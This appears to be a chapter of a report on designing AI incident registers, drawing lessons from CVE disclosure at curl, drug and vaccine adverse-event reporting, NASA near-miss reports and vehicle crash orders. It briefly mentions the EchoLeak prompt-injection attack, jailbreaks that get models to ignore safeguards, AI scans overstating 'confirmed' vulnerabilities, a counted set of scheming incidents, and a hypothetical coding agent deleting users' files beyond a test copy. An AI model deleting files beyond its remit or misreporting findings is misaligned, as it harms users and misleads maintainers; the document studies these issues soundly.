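Reproducing an AI agent's failure takes many runs and some guesswork about details missing from the report. Flaws in ordinary software are usually easier to check, because a given version of a program tends to do the same thing each time it gets the same input. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, such as a mistake that lets a stranger read someone else's files. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps the main public list of vulnerabilities, which Paeth and colleagues name as an inspiration for the AI Incident Database. The program accepts fairly weak evidence and can publish an entry while people still disagree about it.

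### From a private report to a public fix

If a researcher publishes a flaw before a fix exists, attackers can use it. If nobody ever publishes it, users don't know that they need to update, and the supplier (the company or project that makes the software) can put off fixing it. *Coordinated disclosure* is the usual compromise:

1. The researcher reports the flaw to the supplier in private.
2. The supplier tries to reproduce it and decides whether it is a security problem.
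3. The two agree on an embargo, during which neither publishes the details. Many researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they will publish with or without a fix.
4. The supplier writes and tests a fix.
5. The supplier releases the fix and the details become public, usually with a CVE number.

A recent example comes from curl, a free program for moving data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about 30 billion installations. On September 15, 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the report included a package for reproducing the attack, and curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours. The team cut two weeks from its release schedule and published the fix on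 October 14. Until then, it told the public only that a serious flaw existed and when the details would follow (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, 2026).

The package corroborated Tong's report, as a second source would corroborate a news story. curl's team could use it to run the attack themselves, so they didn't have to trust Tong.

### Who can assign a number

Nearly 500 organizations can assign CVE numbers, according to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). Many are suppliers that number the flaws in their own products. Others are research groups, national response teams and companies that run reward programs for researchers.

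The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, let the organization whose remit fits best, often the supplier, decide first whether to assign a number to a flaw. If the flaw is already public and that organization declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the flaw is real and, if it is, direct somebody else to assign the number. MITRE, the American nonprofit that acts as the program's secretariat, assigns numbers as a last resort. It accepts requests directly from researchers when a supplier won't ask for a number or can't be reached, provided the claim seems valid and new.

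The rules require "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, but not a working attack, a successful reproduction or a second source. A record needs at least one public reference with information about the specific flaw, and it can't serve as its own reference. If an organization still can't decide after a good-faith effort, the rules recommend assigning a number so that people can at least refer to the problem.

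This advice implies that a missed case is at least as bad as a false admission, because an organization that is only 50% sure still assigns a number. Stenberg thinks the program underestimates the harm from unnecessary entries. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg points out that every curl number creates work for security teams around the world without burdening curl itself. If 10,000 teams each spent an hour on an entry that protected nobody, they would lose about five working years in total. curl's developers therefore refuse numbers for flaws they consider too unlikely to affect anyone, which they call "lower than LOW".

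### Published and disputed at the same time

A CVE record can be in one of three states:

- **Reserved:** an organization has set a number aside but hasn't published the details.
- **Published:** the record is public, with a description, a reference and at least one product that is or may be affected.
- **Rejected:** the organization has withdrawn the number, often because it duplicated another or because no vulnerability existed. The number stays on the list with an explanation.

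A published record can be tagged "Disputed". The tag needs an explanation, and program members who display the record must show both. Under the CVE Program's older *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, if an objection was valid but the organization responsible for the record wouldn't change it, an assigner of last resort would add the tag, so the organization couldn't keep a valid objection off its own record.

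This design lets the program issue a warning before everyone agrees it is justified. A security team can read the claim and the objection together, then decide whether to act. If a number was assigned by mistake, anyone who finds it in an old document can look up what happened. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, may remove a record if the account it is based on is discredited.

Outsiders can count rejected numbers because they stay on the list. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted them for runZero in January 2026. He had to search the list's change history, because a record shows only its current version. The table adds together the records withdrawn after publication, whether or not they were disputed.

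| Year in the CVE number | All records | Rejected before publication | Rejected after publication | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 517 | 86 | 126 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 547 | 190 | 105 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 1,545 | 103 | 120 |

For 2025, about 0.3% of published CVE records carried the "disputed" tag, whereas nearly every AI Incident Database title in Atherton's August roundup contained a hedge. The CVE tag is more useful to researchers because it marks a small group of entries they can read or exclude.

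An untagged record isn't necessarily correct. runZero suggests that disputes may be rare because most records are sound, or because objecting takes so much effort that few people bother. People had also had less time to object to the records from 2025.

The tag is also weak evidence of whether an entry is wrong. Of the disputed records from 2025, 13% had been rejected, compared with 44% for 2024 and 12% for 2023. The rest kept the tag, which can stay on a record indefinitely, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*. The CVE Board has acknowledged in its minutes that permanently disputed records remain a problem.

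### The curl bug that became CVE-2020-19909

In July 2019, curl's security team received a report about the setting that controls how long curl waits before retrying a failed transfer. If a user entered an extremely large number, the program couldn't store it properly and could retry much sooner than the user had asked. The team judged this an ordinary bug, fixed it two days later and released the fix that September.

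Four years later, an anonymous person obtained a CVE number for the curl bug. The record went public on August 22, 2023, and curl's developers learned about it three days later from a message on their mailing list, as Stenberg (2023) described in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs*.

curl asked MITRE to reject the record. MITRE refused, because it considered the bug a genuine weakness that could overload a server with repeated requests. It tagged the record as disputed and added a note with the different views. curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023) reproduces MITRE's reply and advises readers not to trust the CVE system blindly.

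The dispute was over whether a bug that mostly inconvenienced the person who typed the number should count as a vulnerability. Everyone agreed about what the code had done, so no further evidence about it could have settled the question. The "disputed" tag looks the same in a case like this as in one where the supplier believes the flaw doesn't exist, and readers can tell the two apart only by the explanation.

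Stenberg next tried to get the severity score reduced. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government service, adds scores and other analysis to CVE records, and it won't remove a record that MITRE considers genuine. NVD replied with the parts of the score it might lower and linked to Reddit discussions to support its reasoning. Stenberg (2023), in *Bogus CVE follow-ups*, called some of the posts excellent but found the method arbitrary, because the writers were pseudonymous and, to his knowledge, none of curl's core developers had taken part. The score later fell to 3.3 out of 10, which Stenberg wrote made the situation somewhat less silly.

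curl has since become one of the organizations that assign numbers, so it now gets the first decision about its own flaws. A researcher challenged one of these decisions in February 2026. The flaw could make curl accept the wrong website's security certificate, but only if the address began with a dot, which the internet's normal naming system doesn't allow. curl had fixed it in December and refused to give it a number. MITRE asked curl for its reasons, asked again in May and June, and finally sided with curl on June 24, 134 days after the dispute reached the project. The CVE Program (2025) had revised its dispute policy the previous July, after complaints that the process was complex and opaque.

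In 2023 MITRE let the anonymous person's record stand, and in 2026 it let curl's refusal stand. The two flaws were different, so this may be a coincidence, but whoever decides first seems to have an advantage when the evidence isn't in dispute. That advantage has limits, since CVE Board minutes describe a dispute in which the organization that objected to a supplier's handling of a report eventually published a record itself.

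### What AI-written reports did to curl

curl used to pay researchers for valid reports, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. AI models made it easy to write a long, technical and entirely wrong report in the hope of a payment. In July 2025, Stenberg wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities, and that about 20% were "AI slop".

The curl project tried several defenses, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. The project closed its bounty on February 1, 2026.

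The reports then improved. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that 15–16% of reports were being confirmed as vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than in 2024. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all showed signs of AI use. By the autumn, Stenberg considered false, machine-written reports practically gone.

Ending the payments may have driven away people who were only after money. Better AI models are probably the more important cause. Although Stenberg's poll was informal, developers from more than 25 other projects told him they had seen the same trend, and those projects are unlikely to have all dropped a bounty at the same time.

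Better reports did not reduce the project's work. At a 5% rate, every 100 reports in 2025 would include 5 vulnerabilities and 95 other reports. At twice the volume and a 16% rate, there would be 32 vulnerabilities and 168 other reports. According to Stenberg, about 43% of reports earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs, which also need fixing. Those would make up 86 of the 168, leaving 82 reports that described neither a vulnerability nor a bug. That is almost as many as the 95 that weren't vulnerabilities in 2025, even though the obvious fakes had disappeared. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that the project was getting more than one report a day and that his wife had become worried about his working hours.

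AI models are now better at finding bugs than at deciding which ones are vulnerabilities. In May 2026, Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, discussed a scan by Anthropic's model Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl accepted one. In November, Anthropic's automated scanning service sent curl 45 more. curl's developers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
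|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report had the problem backward, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports described a real problem, so a register that required only a flaw in the code would have accepted 91% of the reports. curl accepted 11% because it required that the flaw endanger someone.

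The 11% also partly reflects curl's own decisions, because the project has been tightening the criteria for its lowest severity level. This makes its totals hard to read as a trend. In April, Stenberg expected curl to publish about 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and by November it had confirmed 81. The count rose because many more people were searching the code with AI, not because the code had suddenly become worse, and the stricter criteria kept the count from rising further. The amount of searching is a kind of exposure for a vulnerability list, but nobody is measuring it.

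### Overload and the public record

curl's developers refused all vulnerability reports during July 2026 so that they could rest. The CVE Program had warned them that its rules require an answer within 72 hours in some urgent cases. Stenberg replied that they could ignore the reports anyway, and that in the worst case somebody else could assign an emergency number. Nobody needed to. A register that relies on volunteers can impose deadlines, but it can't make them work.

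Since October 26, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public from the start. More than 90% of recent reports fell below high severity, so the project has given up the private stage of coordinated disclosure for most flaws. Attackers get slightly longer to exploit these flaws, which Stenberg accepts in exchange for outside help. Anyone can now comment on a report while it is being assessed. The project labels each report as under assessment, and later gives it a severity level or a label meaning that it isn't a vulnerability. This extends the idea behind the "disputed" tag by letting outsiders object before a CVE number exists.

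Limited resources also affect what happens after publication. NVD now has a "Not Scheduled" status for records that fall outside its declared coverage or that it hasn't prioritized because of resources or other concerns. People can ask it to reconsider. A published record may therefore lack an NVD score because nobody has analyzed it, so a missing score isn't a sign of weak evidence or low severity. The number of records grew by 25% from 2023 to 2024 and by 4% from 2024 to 2025, before the surge of good AI-assisted reports in 2026.

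### Where the system fits AI

Some AI flaws already have CVE numbers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists several in AI agents, including EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an email attack that researchers demonstrated on Microsoft's Copilot. EchoLeak qualifies for the CVE list even if nobody was harmed, because a vulnerability is a hazard.

The program's rules also forbid organizations from rejecting a flaw solely because it involves AI, and they include a tag for products that exist only as online services, as many chatbots do. When an attacker can use a specific weakness in an AI product to steal data or gain access, coordinated disclosure works much as it does for curl.

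Checking a report by reproducing the failure works less well when the problem is an AI model's behavior. A supplier can normally check a software report by running the same steps once, but an AI model's responses vary between runs. Someone who tried a prompt 1,000 times and saw one failure can send in the same screenshot as someone whose first attempt failed. To judge the report, the supplier would need to know the number of attempts as well as the prompt, and "reproduced" would have to mean that the failure occurred at about the reported rate.

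Model updates can also make a reported failure hard to check. A CVE record identifies the affected product with details such as version numbers and dates, and curl users can look up which version they have. A company can change an online model without telling its users, so by the time it checks a report, the version that failed may be gone. A date in the report helps only if the company has kept the old version or its logs.

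It is also harder to say what counts as one flaw in an AI model. The program normally gives separate numbers to flaws that a supplier could fix separately. With curl, a developer can usually point to the lines of code that need changing. Retraining a model, however, might only make a dangerous answer less frequent, for example by reducing it from 5% of attempts to 0.5%. The company might call the flaw fixed, but a user who still got the answer would disagree.

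The same problem affects *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Thousands of differently worded prompts might exploit one weakness or several. The rules also advise against assigning numbers to ways of getting around "inherently imperfect" detection or protection techniques, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. An organization could reasonably apply this advice to most jailbreaks, since no AI company presents its safeguards as perfect.

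Many harms from AI don't involve security. The CVE definition covers weaknesses that damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. A credit model that penalizes people in certain postcodes may damage none of these. Pustozerova and colleagues describe security work as protecting an AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety work as protecting outsiders from the AI system. A security report therefore needs more information about the attacker, but the credit case has no attacker to describe.

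A list of vulnerabilities can't replace a count of incidents. Stenberg notes that AI tends to find curl bugs that no user has run into, so software can have a long list of flaws that have caused very little harm. But Paeth and colleagues point out that even a small error rate in a popular language model can affect thousands of people. A vulnerability list would have one entry for that flaw, while an incident register could have one for each person harmed.

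### Reports for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a broader system, in which AI companies would accept reports about many kinds of flaws, including ones unrelated to security. The system has three parts: a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programs that protect researchers from legal action if they follow those rules, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone a flaw might affect.

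The shared infrastructure addresses a weakness of private disclosure. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a report sent to a single company leaves its competitors' users exposed. Ordinary software has a similar problem when several products share faulty code. Their suppliers can check whether they use that code, whereas an AI company would have to test the prompt on its own models.

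A standard form would make reports easier to compare and reproduce, but curl's experience suggests it wouldn't keep out false ones. Asking people whether they had used AI failed almost immediately, because curl couldn't check the answers. Fields that a company can test, such as the exact prompt, the date and the number of attempts, would be more useful. AI also makes these details easier to supply. Stenberg finds that AI-assisted reports now often include good demonstrations of a flaw, which used to be among the hardest parts of a researcher's work.

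No identifier for AI flaws is yet as widely used as a CVE number. Pustozerova and colleagues cite two efforts modeled on CVE: the AI Vulnerability Database and a separate 2024 proposal by Cattell and Ghosh. They found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. Part of the difficulty is describing the product, because the same model can behave differently with other tools, permissions or stored memories. Whether a flaw found in one agent exists in another is still an open research question.

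If a flaw had its own number, an incident register could attach that number to every event the flaw seemed to have caused. For example, if 300 people reported that the same coding agent had deleted their files by following folder links out of a test copy, editors could keep 300 incident records that all cite one flaw. If the company reproduced the flaw, all 300 reports would become more believable. The editors would still need evidence that each person had lost files, because anyone who had read about the flaw could make up a matching story.

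## Drug side effects and aviation near misses

Drug regulators also receive reports of harm that matches a known side effect but may have another cause. For example, a patient taking a drug that can cause heart attacks may have one for an unrelated reason. Regulators accept the report anyway and look for the cause later. The United States runs a similar register for aviation near misses, where a pilot's word is often the only evidence.

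### The four elements of a drug report

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on *spontaneous reports*, which patients and health workers send in without anyone having asked them. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in effect in the EU since March 18, 2026, sets four minimum elements for a valid report:

1. an identifiable patient
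2. an identifiable reporter
3. at least one suspect medicine
4. at least one suspected reaction

"Identifiable" means only that the recipient can tell the person exists. The patient's age or sex is enough, and the reporter can remain anonymous if the recipient knows that a real person made the report. A social media username alone isn't enough, nor is a claim that "twenty patients" fell ill. Reporters also need first-hand knowledge. If somebody passes on another person's story, the company should try to verify that the patient and a real witness exist.

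None of these elements proves that the drug caused the reaction. If a pharmacist reports that a 60-year-old man had a heart attack the day after he started taking a new tablet, the report is valid even if he would have had the heart attack anyway. A spontaneous report counts as a suspected reaction even if the reporter doesn't mention a cause.

Coincidences like this are common when many people take a product. If 10 million people receive a harmless vaccine, and 1% of similar people die in an ordinary year, about 1,900 of the recipients will die within a week of the injection.

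The severity of a reaction affects how fast a company must report it, but not how much proof the report needs. Companies generally have 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected, starting when they have the four elements.

The guideline is stricter about reports that a company collects in a planned way, such as through a patient support program or a search of an online forum. The company should submit these only if it or the reporter sees at least a reasonable possibility that the drug was responsible. A company that asks thousands of patients about their health will hear about all sorts of illnesses, whereas someone who writes in unprompted usually suspects the drug. By the same reasoning, researchers who search the web for AI incidents should assess the AI's role in each one before counting it.

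### Grading the cause

Specialists can then judge how likely the drug is to have caused the reaction. A common scale comes from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), a Swedish organization that analyzes drug reports from around the world. The table combines explanations of the scale's grades from *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture* and *Adverse Reaction Reporting*, a document from Medsafe, New Zealand's drug regulator.

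| WHO-UMC grade | What it means, in outline |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the reaction, and it stops when the patient stops the drug and returns if the patient restarts it |
| Probable | The timing fits, another cause is unlikely, and the patient improves after stopping the drug |
| Possible | The timing fits, but something else could explain the reaction |
| Unlikely | The timing fits poorly, and little else points to the drug |
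| Conditional | The specialist is waiting for more information |
| Unassessable | There is too little information to judge |

The man's heart attack would probably be "possible", since men of 60 have heart attacks for many reasons.

Experts often disagree about these grades. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) had pairs of specialists grade 48 suspected reactions in South African hospital patients. The two specialists chose the same grade in 34 cases when they used overall judgment, but in only 22 when they used a flowchart with explicit questions.

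Researchers had already flagged every case as a suspected drug reaction, but only 8 of the 96 WHO-UMC ratings were "certain", the top grade, and 34 were "unlikely". A register that published only the certain cases would have left out most of the suspected reactions.

Even a carefully graded report is rarely enough on its own for a warning about a drug. According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, identifying a safety problem typically takes more than one report. The Centre's staff assess a series of cases together using the Bradford Hill criteria, which include the strength of an association and whether different sources find it.

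Restarting a drug to see whether a reaction returns can be dangerous, but an engineer can safely rerun an AI agent on invented data, as Wang and colleagues did. Even a rerun that reproduces the failure wouldn't make an incident "certain" on the WHO-UMC scale, which also requires ruling out other causes in the original case.

### Looking for patterns in the reports

Regulators also look for reactions that people report unusually often with one product. This method, called *disproportionality analysis*, doesn't require knowing how many people took the product.

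*Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (González Mariño, 2026) used it to study a vaccine against the human papillomavirus (HPV). Guillain–Barré syndrome is a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The data come from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the main US register of illnesses after vaccination, and cover people aged 6 to 29 from 2016 to July 2024.

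| | HPV vaccine | All other vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Guillain–Barré reports | 11 | 1,757 |
| Reports of other events | 14,356 | 1,825,303 |
| Total | 14,367 | 1,827,060 |
| Guillain–Barré share | 0.077% | 0.096% |

The *proportional reporting ratio* is the share for one product divided by the share for the others. Here it is (11 / 14,367) / (1,757 / 1,827,060), or about 0.80. In the study, a ratio of 2 or more counts as a signal if there are at least three cases and the difference passes a statistical test. A ratio of 2 would have required 28 Guillain–Barré reports for the HPV vaccine.

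A signal is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the vaccine is dangerous. González Mariño points out that the absence of a signal doesn't show that the vaccine is safe either.

Even many false reports leave the ratio unchanged if they are equally common for every product. If two-thirds of the Guillain–Barré reports were wrong for all vaccines, both shares would fall by two-thirds and the ratio would still be 0.80. That much error is realistic. *Post-licensure safety surveillance of 9-valent human papillomavirus vaccine* checked 42 VAERS reports of possible Guillain–Barré syndrome after the same vaccine. In 28 of them, the illness didn't fit a standard medical definition or the report contained too little information to tell.

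Publicity about one product is a bigger problem, because people report a reaction more often after a news story, a lawsuit or an official warning. The European guideline calls this *stimulated reporting*. If publicity had tripled the Guillain–Barré reports for the HPV vaccine from 11 to 33, the ratio would have risen to 2.4 and produced a signal without any additional illness. Publicity about Guillain–Barré and a different vaccine would have lowered the HPV vaccine's ratio and could have hidden a real problem.

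An AI register could use the same calculation. If 10% of the reports about one coding agent involved deleted files, compared with 5% for other agents, the ratio would be 2. The calculation wouldn't require the number of sessions each agent had run, which companies seldom publish. But one viral story about a deletion could produce the same ratio.

### How many reactions go unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. The median share that had not was 94%. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

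The UK's Yellow Card scheme has similar gaps. Britain started it in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. It asks patients and health workers to report a reaction even if they only suspect that a medicine caused it. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites an estimate that 10% or less of reactions in the UK reached the reporting system. The review also describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4% of which had reached the national program.

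A later study, *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020), found that under-reporting varied widely between vaccines. It compared VAERS reports with illness rates from a separate vaccine-safety monitoring project. VAERS captured between 12% and 64% of Guillain–Barré cases, depending on the vaccine. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, it captured 13% of cases after the ordinary flu vaccine and 76% after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine.

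If both flu vaccines had caused anaphylaxis equally often in equal numbers of people, the pandemic vaccine would have had almost six times as many reports as the other. Publicity during the pandemic may explain some of this difference in reporting.

A general figure for under-reporting cannot correct a count like this. Using Hazell and Shakir's median would mean multiplying every count by about 17 (1/0.06), but the right multiplier for anaphylaxis after the pandemic vaccine was about 1.3 (1/0.76).

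A lower evidence threshold wouldn't recover most of the missing cases, because the threshold is already very low. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had linked under-reporting to health workers' knowledge of reporting and their attitudes toward it. A doctor who doesn't recognize a reaction won't report it, even if the form is easy to fill in.

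### The man who reported becoming the Hulk

VAERS also accepts false reports. James Laidler, an American anesthesiologist, wrote in 2005 that he had once reported to VAERS that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, a comic-book character. The report went into the database. A VAERS representative later contacted him because it was so unusual and asked for permission to delete it. Laidler agreed, but he wrote that the report would still be in the database if he had refused.

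The evidence for this story is imperfect. Selby (2017), in *CDC accepts all manner of reported vaccination effects*, found no original record of the report. Laidler told Selby that the vaccine had been for measles, not flu. But a spokeswoman for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs VAERS with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), confirmed that the story "is true".

VAERS staff noticed Laidler's report because it described an impossible reaction, turning into the Hulk. If he had invented a fever, they would have had no reason to call him. The story therefore shows that VAERS can accept a false report, but not how often it does.

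### Misuse of VAERS counts

At a 2017 hearing, Texas state representative Bill Zedler used VAERS to argue that more people had died from the measles vaccine than from measles. Lindy McGee, a physician, replied that the system doesn't establish causes, and that somebody could report being hit by a truck after a vaccination. Zedler insisted that nobody reports such things. Selby searched the database and found several such reports, including one for a 61-year-old man who died following a heart attack and a car accident ten days after a shot.

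Vice's *Anti-Vaxxers Misuse Federal Data to Falsely Claim COVID Vaccines Are Dangerous* describes the same misuse of VAERS during the COVID-19 pandemic. Millions of people were getting vaccinated in a short time, so many would have fallen ill soon afterward by coincidence.

The timing of reports can also mislead. A 2021 paper by Neil Z. Miller used VAERS to study sudden infant death and treated the large number of deaths reported in the first week after vaccination as a sign of danger. But parents and doctors are more likely to report a death the day after a vaccination than one two months later, which would produce a cluster even if the vaccines were harmless. The journal later retracted the paper. Techdirt's *RFK Jr. Insists Scientific Journal Explain Retraction Of Anti-Vaxx Article He Liked* (2026) covers a letter in which the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., demanded that the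 journal's editor explain the retraction.

The CDC responds mainly by attaching warnings to the data. It tells users that some illnesses follow vaccination by coincidence, and that it takes further studies to find out whether a vaccine was responsible. For COVID-19 vaccines, the CDC also planned a clinical review of reports of death, Guillain–Barré syndrome, anaphylaxis and other serious events.

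The CDC's *VAERS Event Details* explains that, until May 2025, the public files contained only the first report about a patient, vaccine and dose. They now include reports from additional sources, such as a doctor and a parent describing the same illness. The change therefore increases the number of reports, but the added reports describe events that were already in the database.

Critics also dispute how officials search for signals. In September 2026, *The BMJ*, a medical journal, published an investigation alleging that the FDA had ignored flaws in the algorithm for spotting problems with COVID-19 vaccines. Gorski (2026), in *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative*, accused the journal of amplifying an old anti-vaccine story. This dispute concerns the statistical method, so warnings about raw counts can't settle it.

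### NASA's confidential reports

The American register of aviation near misses grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the pilots at TWA.

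The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976.

A report goes through several steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes what happened on a standard form.
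2. At least two analysts with aviation experience read it. They look first for dangers that need an immediate warning, and they may call the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
4. Staff remove the names of people and companies, along with dates and other details that could identify someone, before a report enters the public database.

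The stamped slip can protect the pilot from a penalty. If the FAA later discovers the mistake by other means, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the license. This protection applies only if the mistake was unintentional, the pilot filed the report within ten days, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. It doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

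NASA doesn't verify the reports, and it warns that they can't show how common a problem is. Some people report more readily than others, and a pilot who thinks a controller noticed a mistake has an extra reason to file. The count for a type of mistake could therefore rise because controllers get better at detecting it.

NASA does allow its report counts to be used for one purpose, which is to estimate the minimum number of events. If 500 reports of aircraft leaving their assigned altitude in a given year remain after NASA merges those about the same event, there were probably at least 500 such events. This works only if people rarely invent reports. The 698 incidents in *Scheming in the wild* can't be used this way, because nobody knows how many of the posts were fake.

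### Why the system suits near misses

A near miss may leave nothing for outsiders to examine. If the United crew hadn't described its approach, few people would have known about it. A rule requiring a second source would have excluded the report that TWA's pilots needed.

NASA's rules also give people little reason to lie. Reporters aren't paid, and they get no fame because NASA removes their names. The slip protects only someone who has made a real mistake, so a pilot gains nothing by inventing one. By contrast, curl's bug bounty offered money for a convincing report, and a dramatic screenshot of an AI agent can attract a large audience.

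However, once NASA has removed the names and returned the slip, nobody can ask the reporter another question or check the story against the airline's records, so the report would be a poor basis for a penalty.

Accidents get much stricter treatment. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can examine the wreckage, read the flight recorders, interview witnesses and demand documents before it publishes a probable cause. It took an investigation of this kind to connect the TWA crash with United's near miss.

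The NTSB can apply a stricter standard because a crash leaves more evidence and is worth the cost of an investigation, though severity alone is no reason to demand stronger proof. An AI register that copied NASA's role but not the NTSB's would collect useful warnings, but no one would establish what had happened in the worst cases.

### AI devices in the FDA's database

One of these older systems, the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE), already receives reports about AI. It collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, some of which use AI to read scans or monitor patients. Manufacturers must report certain events, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. As with VAERS, a report doesn't prove that the product caused the harm.

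Reports about medical devices that contain AI often don't establish whether the AI was involved in the failure. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 such reports. They judged that 108 (25%) described problems that might be related to the AI, and that 148 contained too little information to tell. The true share could be as high as 60%, or lower than 25% if some of the 108 had other causes.

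An AI device can also fail because of the data it receives. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 MAUDE reports about devices that use machine learning, and found that problems with input data contributed to 82% of the events. If a technician takes a blurred scan and the software misreads it, the people running a register have to decide whether to count that as an AI failure.

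Only 7% of the events came from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm as faults in the device. A register limited to faults in the AI would miss harm caused by how people use it.

Near misses made up 4% of the 266 events, but they may be underreported, because a doctor who notices an AI device's wrong result and ignores it may see nothing to report. MAUDE also has no equivalent of the slip that gives a pilot a personal reason to file.

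The FDA is combining its databases into a single platform, AEMS. RAPS, an association for people who work in medical regulation, reported that the platform launched on March 11, 2026. The FDA scheduled MAUDE's move to it for May. A shared platform makes reports easier to find, but it can't supply details that reporters left out.

### What AI registers could borrow

A useful first check for AI reports would be whether they have the four elements: a real person or organization affected, a reporter with first-hand knowledge, a named AI system and a specific event. Jer Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion has all four. The Reddit post about a company that had replaced its developers with AI fails the check, because it came from an anonymous account and didn't identify the company. Whoever reviewed the Swedish story about *The Challenge Sverige* would have needed to ask whether the unnamed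 sources had seen the agent delete anything.

But AI users usually lack the training that makes aviation reports easy to interpret. A pilot knows the assigned altitude and can report how many feet the aircraft missed it by. Someone whose AI agent deletes a folder may not know what permissions the agent had, which model it was running or whether an earlier instruction allowed the deletion. AI users also don't have a common form with fields for these details.

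Immunity is harder to copy in AI. The FAA can promise immunity because it controls the penalty that pilots fear. Most people who work on AI have no license to lose, and an employee who reports a near miss is more likely to worry about being fired or sued for revealing secrets. A regulator could reassure the company by waiving its own fines, but that would not address the employee's fears.

Reports are also harder to anonymize when a few companies make the leading models. NASA can publish a report about a Boeing 737 without revealing the airline, because many airlines fly that aircraft. A report that names Claude Opus 4.6 identifies Anthropic, and if the event happened inside the company, a few details about the test could reveal who reported it. If the register removes the model's name, other users can't tell whether the warning applies to them. The register could send the full version to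 a small group of analysts and publish only the general hazard, but readers would then have to trust analysts whose evidence they couldn't see.

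## Crash reports for automated vehicles

Pilots can decide whether to tell NASA about a mistake, but companies that make or operate automated vehicles in the United States must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. NHTSA has required these reports since June 2021, when it issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021).

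The order covers two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system* does all the driving, at least under some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A *Level 2 driver assistance system*, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. In May 2026, the agency decided to keep the order unchanged for now. It also plans to write the order into its regulations, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

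### An allegation is enough

A company has to report a crash once it has "notice" of it, which means information from any source and in any form, including signals from the vehicle, news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. The duty applies "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts". If an owner emails a carmaker that the car hit a cyclist while driver assistance was on, the company must report the crash even if its engineers don't believe the story. This is a lower threshold than the "reasonable belief" standard in state law on AI developers.

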